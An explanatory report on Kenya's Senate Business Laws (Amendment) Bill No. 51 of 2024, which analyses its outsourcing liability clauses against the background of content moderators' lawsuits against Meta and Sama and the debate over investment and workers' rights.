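# Kenya's 2024 Business Laws Amendment, Mercy Mutemi and the liability of companies that outsource work

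## The lawsuits against Meta and two bills with the same name

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024, is a Kenyan bill that would make outsourcing firms answerable for their workers' employment claims. In business process outsourcing (BPO), a client company pays another firm to carry out a recurring task, such as moderating content or labelling data for AI, and that firm hires the workers. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill in late 2024. At the time, Meta, the owner of Facebook, was fighting two lawsuits in Nairobi over content moderators who had worked for its contractor Sama, and many people saw the bill as protection for client companies like Meta. The Senate passed it in August 2025, but in July 2026 it was still before the National Assembly, the other house of Parliament.

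People often call the bill a law, partly because President William Ruto signed a different bill with the same title in December 2024. The outsourcing clauses are hard to understand without knowing about the lawsuits, which depend on who employed the moderators.

### Who hired the moderators and who ran the work

A content moderator reviews posts, images and videos and removes those that break a platform's rules. Sama did this work for Facebook from March 2019 to early 2023. Its Nairobi office served Eastern and Southern Africa and recruited many of its staff from other countries, including Ethiopia and South Africa. Much of what is known about the arrangement comes from sworn statements that a labour court judge summarised in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023).

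Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, told the court that Meta had outsourced moderation to Sama's parent company, which had then subcontracted it to the Kenyan subsidiary. If so, the subsidiary, which hired the moderators, had no direct legal relationship with Meta. But a paragraph earlier in the same statement, she said the Kenyan firm had entered into two contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for data annotation. Neither company showed the judge any of the contracts, and this later counted against them.

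Both sides agreed that moderators worked through a Meta system called SRT, which fed them "tickets" (items to review). The moderators applied Meta's content policies, and Sama confirmed that nobody could do the job outside SRT. The two sides disagreed about supervision. Alwala said that Sama's own managers tracked the work. The moderators said that SRT recorded their speed, accuracy and even bathroom breaks, and that Sama's managers merely copied the results onto payslips.

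Mahlet Yilma Lemma, one of the claimants, said she answered a 2019 advertisement for Amharic-speaking call centre agents and learned what the job was only in training. She said her trainers told her to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video and decide within a minute, and that she had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day. Sama denied that it pressed anyone to meet a 60-second limit and called a thousand items a day impossible. It also said its offer letters clearly named the job as content moderation.

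*Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024), a report for TIME, put the pay at as little as $1.50 an hour. A 2021 job offer in the court file gives a basic salary of 40,000 shillings a month plus 20,000 for working away from home. An AP report, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, converted the 60,000 total to $414. For a 40-hour week, that is roughly $2.40 an hour before tax, or about $1.60 without the allowance, so TIME's figure looks right for the bottom of the pay scale.

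The moderators watched killings, mutilation and sexual violence for this money. Sama accepted that the material was hazardous but said it provided counsellors on call around the clock, sessions every two weeks and medical insurance that covered mental health. One claimant, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, replied that the counsellors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists and that the insurance barely paid for real treatment.

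### Two petitions

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked as a moderator for Sama, filed the first lawsuit in May 2022. He sued Sama, Meta Platforms Inc and Meta's Irish subsidiary on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists the main allegations as human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. Mercy Mutemi of the Kenyan firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates took the case, with support from Foxglove, a British non-profit that works to hold big technology companies to account. The same team brought the second lawsuit.

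That case began after Sama told its moderators in January 2023 that it was leaving content moderation, and 260 of them stood to lose their jobs by the end of March. Forty-three went to the labour court on 17 March. They called the redundancies a sham and a reprisal for Motaung's suit, and they accused Meta of telling its new contractor, Majorel, to reject anyone who had worked at Sama. Sama replied that it had chosen to concentrate on annotating data for AI and so had no moderation jobs left to offer. Majorel said that it alone set its hiring criteria.

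More moderators joined within weeks, though sources differ on the total. The title of the April 2023 ruling, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), puts it at 183. AP counted some 185, and *Kenya*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, which studies multinationals, says more than 180. The sum at stake is even less certain. AP reported that the moderators wanted $1.6 billion, but Nothias gives the figure of 1.6 billion for a third lawsuit, so AP may have confused the two cases. In that lawsuit, which doesn't concern anyone's employment, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war and ask for a restitution fund. The case is in the High Court, where it was due back on 12 November 2026, according to Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026).

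Meta has used the same two defences against both groups of workers, one of which is that Kenyan courts lack jurisdiction. Its lawyers argued that the two Meta companies are American and Irish, do not trade in Kenya and have no physical or virtual presence there, and that the Kenyan Constitution cannot bind them. Mutemi answered that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns revenue from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax.

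Meta's other defence is that it never employed the moderators, who had written contracts with Sama. Against this, Mutemi cited a 2005 Court of Appeal decision, *C.P.C Industrial Products v Kosgei*, for the rule that a party which assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work harms someone. This defence matters most for the Senate bill, since a client company that loses on jurisdiction can still win on employment.

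### The June 2023 ruling on who the employer was

Meta lost the first rulings on jurisdiction. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case and gave Motaung a chance to serve the papers abroad properly. In April Justice Mathews Nderi rejected Meta's objections in the second case.

Justice Byram Ongaya went much further on 2 June 2023, when he ruled on the moderators' request for interim protection. Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as whoever has entered into a contract of service, and includes that person's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". Ongaya took the essentials of employment to be an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control. He found that the moderators did Meta's work in Meta's digital workspace, under Meta's standards, and that Meta paid them through Sama. He therefore concluded that the Meta companies were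 the "primary or principal employers" and that Sama, as their agent, was also an employer under the Act.

This striking result rested on a thin record. Ongaya had thrown out Meta's sworn statement because its certification was dated in the future, although he noted that Meta's lawyers had made most of the same points in argument. He also threw out Majorel's statements, because the advocate who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. He repeatedly mentioned the missing contracts. He accepted that Meta was entitled to outsource, and contrasted the case with *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), where a written agreement had helped to show that the contractor was the sole employer. A client company that produced a clear contract might have done better before the same judge.

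Ongaya was also deciding only whether the moderators had a strong enough case for temporary orders. He barred the redundancies, extended expiring contracts until the end of the case and ordered proper psychiatric care. Foxglove (2023) said the ruling could "blow a hole" in the outsourcing model if the court confirmed it at the main hearing. Mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, failed later that year, and in December the labour court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

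### What the Court of Appeal decided

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal delivered two judgments, and they point in different directions.

The better-known judgment, Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. Meta had wanted to be removed from the cases before any trial. The judges said its objections depended on disputed facts: whether it did business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there, and whether it employed the moderators. A court can settle these questions only after a full hearing, and it should strike out a suit early only when the suit is plainly hopeless. The judges said they would avoid the merits, so the judgment allows the workers to take Meta to trial but leaves open whether Meta was their employer.

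The second judgment, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), decided three appeals against Ongaya's ruling, this time in the companies' favour. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reported that the judges set his orders aside because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage. Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the judges also objected that the orders had no fixed end date and that Ongaya had made them before hearing the companies' side.

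In June 2023 a court found that Meta was the true employer, and campaigners and commentators still cite the ruling for this. But the orders based on that finding are no longer in force, and the appeal judges have sent the question of whether Meta was the employer to trial.

The cases have been slow to reach trial, and neither appears to have produced a final judgment. Perrigo thought in December 2024 that both would probably be heard in 2025. Nothias, drawing on remarks from March 2026, still described them as ongoing and free to proceed to trial. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, treated Meta's responsibility as unsettled on 17 November 2026. Ngugi was reporting a call by the Oversight Lab, a rights organisation that Mutemi now heads, for compensation and tighter rules.

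Sama gave notice in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing more work from Meta, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

### The act about banks and the bill about outsourcing

In November 2024, Kenya's government printer published two bills ten days apart, both called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024. The first clause of each gives its title once enacted as the Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024, so readers can tell the two apart only by their bill numbers and contents.

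| | National Assembly Bill No. 49 | Senate Bill No. 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Kimani Ichung'wah | Aaron Cheruiyot |
| Gazetted | 1 November 2024 | 11 November 2024 |
| Main subjects | Banking, microfinance, standards, special economic zones | Foreign investment, employment, housing, counterfeit goods |
| Outsourcing clauses | None | Clauses 10 to 12 |
| Outcome | In force since 27 December 2024 as Act No. 20 of 2024 | Passed the Senate in August 2025; not law as of July 2026 |

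The National Assembly bill moved quickly. The parliamentary tracker Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) records a first reading on 13 November, a third reading on 4 December and presidential assent on 11 December. According to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025), the Act, among other changes, raises the minimum core capital of a bank from 250 million to 10 billion shillings by the end of 2029, brings "buy now pay later" lenders under the central bank, and limits the benefits of companies in special economic zones to ten years.

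EY lists six statutes that the 2024 Act amends, covering banking, the central bank, microfinance, standards, special economic zones and accreditation. The outsourcing clauses would amend the Employment Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and neither is on the list. An accounting firm's summary is weaker evidence than the enacted text, and Parliament did change the bill before passing it (the original gave banks only until 2027 to raise their capital). But the Senate first took up the outsourcing clauses in March 2025, almost three months after the 2024 Act came into force, which suggests that they were not already law.

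Most of the Senate bill, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), covers subjects other than outsourcing, such as how foreign investors register, how lenders repossess affordable housing and what inspectors do with counterfeit goods. The outsourcing clauses take up about two pages. They redefine "employee" and "employer" and add section 5A to the Employment Act, which would make the outsourcing firm responsible for claims under its workers' contracts. This section is easy to confuse with the "section 5A" in the National Assembly bill of the same name, as introduced, which belonged to the Standards Act and dealt with registering manufacturers.

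Ruto added to the confusion on 9 December 2024, two days before he signed the banking measure, when he told a town hall that "we have changed the law" so that nobody would take Sama to court again. Perrigo pointed out that the outsourcing change was still a bill in the Senate and would protect Sama's clients rather than Sama.

Later accounts have been less precise. SOMO discusses the "Business Laws (Amendment) Bill" without giving its number, repeats Ruto's words without correcting them, and quotes Mutemi describing "parliament enacting it". A reader who looks up the title will find an act that took effect in December 2024. That act did not change the moderators' claims, but the reader could easily conclude that Kenya has shielded Meta ever since.

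## What the outsourcing clauses say and whom they would protect

The outsourcing clauses have not changed since the government printer published them in the Kenya Gazette in November 2024. The Senate's committee reported the bill "without amendments" on 7 August 2025, according to the Senate of Kenya's *Votes and Proceedings* (2025), and senators passed it the same day. The bill then went to the National Assembly.

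Clause 10 would rewrite definitions in the Employment Act. Clause 11 would add section 5A, which contains the liability rule, to the same Act. Clause 12 would rewrite definitions in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Some reports, including *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025), mistakenly place the liability rule in clause 10. The mistake is understandable because section 5A applies only to an "employer", and clause 10 determines who counts as one.

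### The new definitions in clause 10

The current Employment Act defines an employee as someone who works for wages or a salary, and includes apprentices and indentured learners. Clause 10 would extend the definition to anyone who works "within a business process outsourcing arrangement or an information technology enabled service", on site or remotely. Sama's moderators had written contracts and monthly salaries, so the change would make no difference to workers like them. It could matter more to freelancers who label data at home, because the added words do not mention wages. But the bill still defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, so a freelancer might count as an employee without having an employer.

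The current definition of an employer covers any "person, public body, firm, corporation or company" that has such a contract. Clause 10 would shorten this to "a person" and add that the employment may be remote or on site. It would also drop "factor", an old term for a merchant's agent, from the people who count as employers alongside that person. Neither cut is likely to change much, because Kenyan law generally treats a company as a person and "agent" stays in the definition. Justice Ongaya relied on the word "agent" in 2023 when he ruled that Sama was Meta's agent and that both were employers.

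The bill also leaves the Act's definition of a contract of service as it is, which may matter more than anything clause 10 changes. The contract can be oral or written, "expressed or implied", so a moderator whose only written contract is with the outsourcing firm can still argue that the client also entered into an implied contract by running the work.

The bill would define business process outsourcing in the Act for the first time, as the transfer of an organisation's "recurring internal activities and decision rights" to an outside provider under a contract. The words "decision rights" fit poorly when the client keeps control. Sama's moderators applied Meta's policies inside Meta's system, so workers in their position could argue that the client handed over the activity but kept the decisions, and that the arrangement was therefore not outsourcing as the bill defines it. That argument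 might not help them much, because section 5A also covers providers of an "Information Technology Enabled Service", a term the bill does not define.

### Section 5A and the safety rules in clause 12

Section 5A would apply to an employer that operates as an outsourcing company or provides IT-enabled services. Under paragraph (a), the firm would have to ensure that an employee who works remotely or on its own site has the necessary tools, equipment and resources, even if they belong to a "third beneficiary" of the employee's services, meaning the client company. Under this rule, Sama would have been responsible if SRT, Meta's moderation system, had stopped working, even though Sama could not repair it. An outsourcing firm would need to secure access and support in its contract with the client. "Resources" might include counselling, but the paragraph ties them to performing the job effectively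 and does not mention the worker's health.

Paragraph (b) makes the outsourcing firm answerable for "any claim" that a worker brings over the contract of service. This mostly restates existing law, since a company that signs an employment contract already has to honour it. The new part is that the firm may not argue in its defence that it "was not in fact the beneficiary" of the employee's work. Sama, for example, could no longer tell a court that its moderators worked for Facebook's benefit and should take their complaints there. In 2023, however, Sama gave evidence that its own managers supervised the moderators, which counts against that argument.

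Paragraph (b) restricts only what the firm may say in its defence against the worker. It would not stop the firm from paying a claim and then recovering the money from the client, if their contract allowed it.

Clause 12 would put the same wide definition of an employee into the safety act, which now covers people who work under a contract of employment. It would also add "employer" to the act's list of definitions and rewrite "workplace" to include an "on site or remote location". The current wording already covers any "location" where a worker is in the course of employment, so a moderator's home arguably counts now. The bill would not change the definition of "occupier", which may matter more to clients. That term covers whoever actually occupies a workplace, as well as employers. A client that does not run the office would be an occupier only if a court found that it was an employer.

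### Whether workers could still sue the client

TechCabal's early report, *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, treated the bill as a tightening of the rules on outsourcing firms. A commercial lawyer told the site that such rigid liability could deter companies worried about risk and compliance costs. The report's reading fits the bill's wording, since every duty in section 5A falls on the outsourcing firm. But TechCabal described the Court of Appeal's September 2024 judgment as one that let workers sue outsourcing firms in Kenya, when the dispute was over whether they could sue Meta. The bill came less than two months after the court refused to release Meta, the contractor's client, from the case, so making the contractor responsible could also be read as a way to protect the client.

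Perrigo saw the benefit to clients but overstated it when he wrote that the text "explicitly prevents" workers from drawing companies such as Meta or OpenAI into lawsuits against their contractors. No clause does this, and section 5A(b) does not contain a word such as "only" or "solely" that would make the outsourcing firm's responsibility exclusive.

The 34 tech workers who challenged the bill in court argue that it places liability solely on outsourcing firms and so "effectively shields" multinationals, as Wanjiku reported. Francis Atwoli of the trade union federation COTU made a similar complaint in The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025), and added that the bill puts "undue liability" on local outsourcing firms. Mutemi went further, saying in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) that the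 bill "grants immunity to tech companies". The workers' phrase is a fair prediction of what a court might decide, but the bill has no clause granting immunity.

A court could still infer some protection for clients. A client's lawyers would probably start from the words "any claim" in section 5A(b). They could argue that by making the outsourcing firm responsible for every claim on the employment contract, Parliament chose that firm to pay and excluded the client. They could add that section 5A treats the outsourcing firm as the employer and the client as a beneficiary, which suggests two separate roles. The ban on the beneficiary defence would help them too, because it means that which company gained from the work does not matter to the worker's claim.

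If the judge then asked what the clauses were for, the client could point to the memorandum attached to the bill, in which Cheruiyot gave the bill's purpose as "a conducive environment for doing business". It could also cite his speech at the end of the Senate debate in June 2025. In Mzalendo's transcript, he names outsourcing among the sectors whose laws Kenya must amend to compete.

The workers' lawyers could reasonably reply that making one company responsible does not release another. The Employment Act already allows for two employers, since it counts an employer's agent as an employer. Section 5A(b) takes a defence away from the outsourcing firm and gives none to the client. Cheruiyot's statements also help clients less than they first appear to. He said in The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* that the bill would not undermine workers' rights because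 Kenyan labour laws would still apply to employment disputes.

The workers could also rely on the Constitution. Article 48 guarantees access to justice, and under Article 24 a law that limits a right must specifically express the intention to do so. Cheruiyot, the bill's sponsor, stated in the memorandum that it "does not limit any fundamental rights or freedoms". A client that claimed the law implicitly bars workers from suing it would have to explain how Parliament had limited a right despite that statement.

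On the wording alone, the workers have the better case. The bill would still help clients, because it would give them a new argument, and a judge unsure which company should pay might take section 5A as a reason to choose the contractor. It would be less useful for getting out of a case early, because the Court of Appeal lets judges strike out only plainly hopeless suits, and a suit that depends on a disputed reading of a new section is hardly one of those.

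### One moderator with three claims

Suppose an outsourcing firm in Nairobi hires a moderator, and a foreign client controls her work much as the moderators say Meta controlled theirs. She says that she is owed wages, that the videos gave her post-traumatic stress disorder, and that her treatment breached her constitutional rights to dignity and fair labour practices. The table compares her position today with what it would be if the bill had been in force when these things happened.

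| Claim | Whom she could sue now | Whom she could sue under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages | The outsourcing firm, and the client if she can show that it was also her employer | The same companies, but the firm loses the beneficiary defence and the client gains an argument from section 5A |
| Psychological injury | The outsourcing firm as employer, and the client either as employer or for negligence | The same companies, but the client could argue that the claim relates to the employment contract and belongs with the firm |
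| Breach of constitutional rights | Both companies, though a foreign client may deny that the Constitution binds it | Both companies, and the client could still make the same denial |

Section 5A would most affect the wages claim. The debt arises directly from the employment contract, which the outsourcing firm signed. With a Kenyan company responsible by statute, a judge would have little reason to look for a second employer. This would suit the moderator as long as the firm could pay. If it had closed or run out of money, she would need the client to pay, and she would have to prove an implied contract or an agency relationship while the client cited section 5A against her.

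The injury claim is harder to predict because she could frame it in more than one way. If she alleged that her employer had failed to provide a safe workplace, she would again have to show who employed her. If she alleged negligence, she could argue that the client owed her a duty of care because it chose the material and set the pace, regardless of who had signed her contract. The 2005 appeal decision on companies that assign and supervise outsourced work, which Mutemi cited against Meta, supports this argument, and the bill does not amend the law of negligence. The client would reply that section 5A(b) covers any claim "in relation to" the contract of service, and that an injury at work relates to it. A court could accept this, although the phrase reads more naturally as describing the outsourcing firm's responsibility than as limiting anyone else's.

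The Work Injury Benefits Act is also an obstacle to injury claims, because it sends many claims against employers to an administrative compensation scheme instead of a court. The bill does not amend that Act. A client that denies being the employer would find it hard to claim the scheme's protection for employers.

The amendment bill would change the constitutional claim least, because Kenya's Bill of Rights binds "all persons", including companies, and an amendment to the Employment Act cannot alter that. Meta disputes, among other points, whether the Bill of Rights binds a foreign company with no office in Kenya, and the amendment bill does not address this.

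### The effect on the cases against Meta

In December 2024 Mutemi told Perrigo that the bill was unlikely to affect the moderators' cases directly. She reasoned that the cases allege violations of human rights, which the Constitution protects, so they could go ahead however Parliament changed employment law. This is hard to reconcile with her later description of the bill as immunity. If moderators can still sue Meta over trafficking, discrimination or loss of dignity, the bill gives Meta partial protection at most.

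Her argument is right about those claims, but the lawsuits contain others. Perrigo's summary includes unfair dismissal and breaches of labour law. Kenyan courts discourage constitutional petitions when a statute already offers a remedy, so Meta could ask the trial judge to decide the claims over pay and dismissal under the Employment Act. The case that the 43 moderators began in March 2023 is more vulnerable to such a request than Motaung's, because it started with a dispute over redundancies. Even a claim based on the constitutional right to fair labour practices may depend on who the employer was, and a judge would naturally consult the Employment Act's definition of an employer.

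The timing of events gives the moderators better protection. Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in early 2023, and none of the bill's 24 clauses applies the changes to past events or to cases already in court. Kenyan courts, like others in the common-law tradition, presume that a new law does not alter existing rights and liabilities unless Parliament makes that intention clear. The presumption would cover the wage and dismissal claims as well as the constitutional ones. It would also cover claims by the 1,108 people whom Sama said in April 2026 it would lay off, if the events behind those claims happened before the bill took effect.

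Meta could try to get around this with two arguments. Courts sometimes apply a law to past events if it only clarifies what the old law meant, and Meta could say that the new definition of an employer is such a clarification. But the definition keeps nearly all the old wording, so little in it would help Meta. Courts also tend to apply new rules of procedure to pending cases. The only part of section 5A that looks procedural is the ban on the beneficiary defence, and it would restrict Sama's arguments rather than the moderators'. The National Assembly could remove the doubt by adding a clause on pending cases, though a clause that ended them would invite a constitutional challenge.

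The bill matters more for workers whom outsourcing firms hire after it takes effect. Perrigo thought a change in the law might "stave off any lasting precedent" from the Meta cases. If a judge eventually rules that Meta was the moderators' employer, the ruling will probably be based on the old definitions. The next client to face such a claim could argue that section 5A had made the ruling out of date.

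## Mutemi's criticism and the argument about investment

### What Ruto told the town hall

At a town hall in Nairobi on 9 December 2024, President Ruto justified the outsourcing clauses by citing Sama's legal troubles. "Those people were taken to court, and they had real trouble," he said, as Perrigo reported. "They really bothered me." He said "we have changed the law" and promised that nobody would take the company to court again "on any matter". He added that Sama had planned to move to Uganda, and presented the change as a way to compete with India and the Philippines for outsourcing work.

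Kenya had not changed the law. The Senate bill was four weeks old that day and senators had yet to debate it. Ruto signed the banking bill, not this one, two days later. The claim also reversed the bill's content, because section 5A puts liability on firms like Sama, and any protection would go to their clients.

The mistake about the bill's status may have been innocent. The trade ministry had first put the banking and outsourcing proposals into a single draft, which it described in a public notice, *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*. By mid-November Parliament had them as two bills, which probably share a name because they came from the same draft. Ruto may have thought that the bill he was about to sign contained both sets of proposals. His office did not respond when TIME asked for comment.

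The speech still gives critics good evidence of motive, because Ruto linked a change in the law to one company's court cases, even if he misdescribed the change. The workers who challenged the bill in court went further and said that Sama had "begged him for protection", according to Mutura (2025), in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. But the remark that Perrigo quoted, "They really bothered me", could mean that Sama had pressed Ruto for help, or only that its troubles had worried him.

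### Who asked for the clauses, and when

Cheruiyot had already defended the bill on X. In posts reported by Kenyans.co.ke, he wrote that the trade ministry had collected proposals from various industries and that this one was for "the players in the B.P.O space". He said that the sector employed thousands of people and could employ millions, and that the industry insisted on the change. He did not name the companies that had asked for it.

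Cheruiyot told people who feared for workers' rights that "the employment agreement is between the Kenyan employee and the BPO", so Kenyan law would apply to any dispute. That is true of disputes with the outsourcing firm, but it assumes that the client is not also an employer, which the moderators have spent years contesting. He also suggested tightening the drafting so that outsourcing firms would "observe an even higher standard of labour practice", and invited the public to write to the Senate's trade committee. The Senate passed the clauses the following August without amending them.

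"Meta has not advocated for changes to these laws," a spokesperson told TIME. No public document contradicts this, although the workers' petition alleges heavy lobbying by big technology companies. According to a photo caption in Kenyans.co.ke's *Ruto Intervenes to Save Meta From Prosecution in Kenya*, Ruto was with Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, at State House in March 2024. The caption does not give the subject of the meeting, which took place six months before the ministry began its consultation.

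Outsourcing firms could have wanted the clauses without any prompting from Meta, even though the clauses make the firms themselves liable. These firms depend on a few large foreign clients and benefit if those clients feel safe in Kenya.

Many people saw the bill as a response to the Court of Appeal's refusal to release Meta from the moderators' cases, because it came so soon afterwards. The law firm Spencer West's *Legal Alert* (2024) dates the announcement of the draft to 1 November, and Ali's *State reviews laws to improve business operating environment* (2024) reported a meeting about it three days later.

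| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The trade ministry invites proposals from the public |
| 20 September | The Court of Appeal lets the cases against Meta go ahead |
| 23–27 September | The ministry holds consultation workshops |
| 1 November | The ministry announces its draft bill |
| 4 November | Officials ask business groups and others to comment on the draft |
| 11 November | The government printer publishes the Senate bill |

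The consultation opened a week before the ruling, so the project as a whole was not a reaction to it, but the outsourcing clauses may have been. The ministry had asked for views on six subjects, including manufacturing taxes and counterfeit goods. Employment law was not on the list, although a request for ways to "de-risk private investments" could cover it. No draft of the clauses from before 20 September appears to be public. The workshops began on the Monday after the ruling, so worried companies could ask for help early, and the ministry then had five weeks to write three short clauses.

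An earlier draft would not settle the matter, because the lawsuits are much older than the appeal ruling. Motaung sued in May 2022, and Justice Ongaya named Meta as the principal employer in June 2023. The ministry itself connected the clauses to litigation. It wrote that the safety law did not recognise the relationship between employers and contractors in outsourcing, which had led to "several cases", and that some firms were delaying or reconsidering their entry into Kenya as a result. It did not name the cases or the firms, but the lawsuits over Sama's moderators fit the description. The dates cannot show whether the appeal ruling prompted the clauses, but the ministry's explanation makes it likely that lawsuits of this kind did.

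### What Mutemi and the unions object to

Mutemi agrees with the bill's sponsors on some points. She told Perrigo in December 2024 that the law needed to change to reflect gig and platform work, in which people pick up individual jobs, often through an app. She also wanted more jobs for young people, "one hundred percent". But she said that this bill offered workers no protection and put the interests of outsourcing firms and technology companies ahead of workers' rights. She rejected the idea that Kenya had to accept this in return for growth, saying of the notion that development "can only come at the expense of exploitation, that needs to die".

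Her language was harsher in August 2025, after the Senate vote. In an interview with The EastAfrican, which Nation quoted, she said the bill's immunity would cover even companies that "persistently underpay, discriminate against and exploit tech workers", and called it a betrayal of the people who power Kenya's digital economy. In an April 2026 interview, which Owuor (2026) reported in *Mutemi*, she described a business model in which companies recruit people desperate enough to accept any conditions, exploit them for a short time and fire them, before the cycle repeats with a new kind of work. She objected to the way companies organise the work, not to Kenyans training AI.

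Mutemi's complaint that workers get nothing from the bill is close to the truth. The duty to provide tools and the ban on the beneficiary defence could help workers a little. But the outsourcing clauses do not cover pay, exposure to violent material or psychiatric care, which are among the moderators' main grievances. They also contain no rules specific to gig work, where she most clearly agrees the law is out of date.

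Mutemi is less convincing when she says that the bill protects outsourcing firms, which would gain only if reassured clients sent them more work.

The Kenya Union of Gig Workers objected within weeks of the bill's publication. Its acting general secretary, Ellam Brian, likened the bill to modern slavery and said it would violate workers' rights, as Kihaki (2024) reported in *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*. Brian cited the constitutional right to fair administrative action, which he said guaranteed aggrieved people a way to seek redress. In the same report, Cheruiyot again answered that Kenyan labour law would apply. That law offers little protection to many of Brian's members, because companies often treat gig workers as self-employed and much of Kenya's labour law protects only employees.

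The trade union federation COTU joined the criticism in September 2025. Its secretary general, Francis Atwoli, asked the Senate to recall the bill, amend the provisions that he said insulated multinationals from accountability, and check the rest against Article 41 of the Constitution (Mutura, 2025, *Cotu wants Senate to recall Bill on multinationals*). Article 41 protects fair labour practices and the right to join a union. The outsourcing clauses do not mention unions, so the connection is indirect. If the law treats only the contractor as the employer, a union may be unable to bargain with the client company that sets the pace of the work.

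Mutura's report included no reply from Cheruiyot to Atwoli. Two days earlier, she had reported his general argument that Kenya must change the law to keep investment and create jobs. Neither that argument nor his reply to the gig workers addresses the central objection, that a worker may need to sue the client as well as the contractor.

### Whether fewer lawsuits would bring more jobs

No available evidence isolates the effect of the lawsuits on outsourcing jobs or investment in Kenya. The sponsors' argument is plausible in principle, since a client choosing between Nairobi and Manila will consider the risk of being sued. Many people in the industry feared that the Sama case would scare off clients, according to *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?*, a 2025 AFP report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. But nobody has shown how much this risk matters compared with wages,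 taxes and language skills. The bill might not reduce the risk much, because section 5A would give clients a disputed legal argument rather than a clear exemption.

The most widely quoted jobs forecast comes from the consultancy Genesis. The Star reported its estimate that outsourcing could employ 100,000 people in three or four years, up from about 35,000, if government policy helped. AFP reported that the industry's new association wanted cheaper work permits and tax breaks. Festus Kiragu, who runs the Kenyan arm of the outsourcing firm CloudFactory, wanted the government to market Kenya to outsourcing clients as it does to tourists.

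Robles's blog post for an outsourcing vendor, *Kenya Launches BPO Alliance to Create 100,000 Jobs, Boost Global Competitiveness*, lists two more requests from the industry's alliance. The alliance wants any outsourcing firm that creates more than 300 jobs to receive special economic zone benefits, wherever the firm is based. It also wants a standard rate for transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, which affect where they pay tax. None of the requests in either report concerns lawsuits.

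Robles also names Genesis as the alliance's secretariat and Sama as one of its four founding members, so the forecast comes from a consultancy with close ties to the industry. Reports of the forecast also differ, since AFP gave a total of 100,000 jobs, while Robles wrote of 100,000 new ones, which would bring the total to about 135,000.

Ruto cited Sama's planned move to Uganda as proof that lawsuits drive companies away. His account is the only evidence for the plan, and Sama did not respond to TIME's request for comment. Sama still had more than 1,100 workers in Nairobi 16 months later, although the outsourcing clauses had not become law. It may have stayed because it expected the clauses to pass, but it operated without their protection.

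Other companies announced plans to expand while the lawsuits were pending. The government's investment agency described several of these plans in *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO) investment opportunity in Kenya* (2026). CCI Global, which has a $50 million call centre outside Nairobi, employed about 5,500 people and hoped to employ more than 20,000 within a few years. Teleperformance had 1,800 full-time employees and planned to have as many as 10,000 in five years.

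CCI's staff answer calls for airlines, banks and retailers, so its clients have less reason to fear a case like Motaung's. Teleperformance is a better test because it offers content moderation in Kenya, and it still planned to grow. It said working with government ministries had improved "legal clarity", which suggests it cares about the law, though the Senate bill was not in force. Both companies' growth plans are ambitions in a brochure for investors, and they might have planned to hire even more if nobody had sued Meta.

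The same brochure contains figures that a supporter of the bill could use. It puts Kenya's BPO market at $180 million in 2021, $240 million in 2023 and $270 million in 2025, so the market grew about 15% a year in the first two years and 6% a year in the next two. The slowdown came after Kenyan courts began ruling against Meta, but other pressures could explain it. An agent serving international customers earns about $336 a month in Kenya, compared with $264 in Egypt, $220 in India and $196 in Rwanda. AI also threatens the industry, and the Mastercard Foundation has publicised an estimate that it may affect 40% of tasks in African outsourcing by 2030.

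To separate the effect of the lawsuits from these pressures, a researcher would need evidence such as clients' records of why they chose another country, or a comparison with similar countries where nobody had sued. The ministry could have helped by naming the firms it said were holding back.

The wage figures also bear on Mutemi's claim that Kenya can have both jobs and decent conditions. Kenya attracts work even though several rivals pay less, so cheap labour is not its only advantage. But a firm that already costs more than its competitors may struggle to pass on the cost of better psychiatric care. Kiragu suggested a modest improvement in which moderators would do the work for two months and then move to something else. He also said workers want these jobs because they pay a premium.

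### The 2026 layoffs and Sama's liquidation

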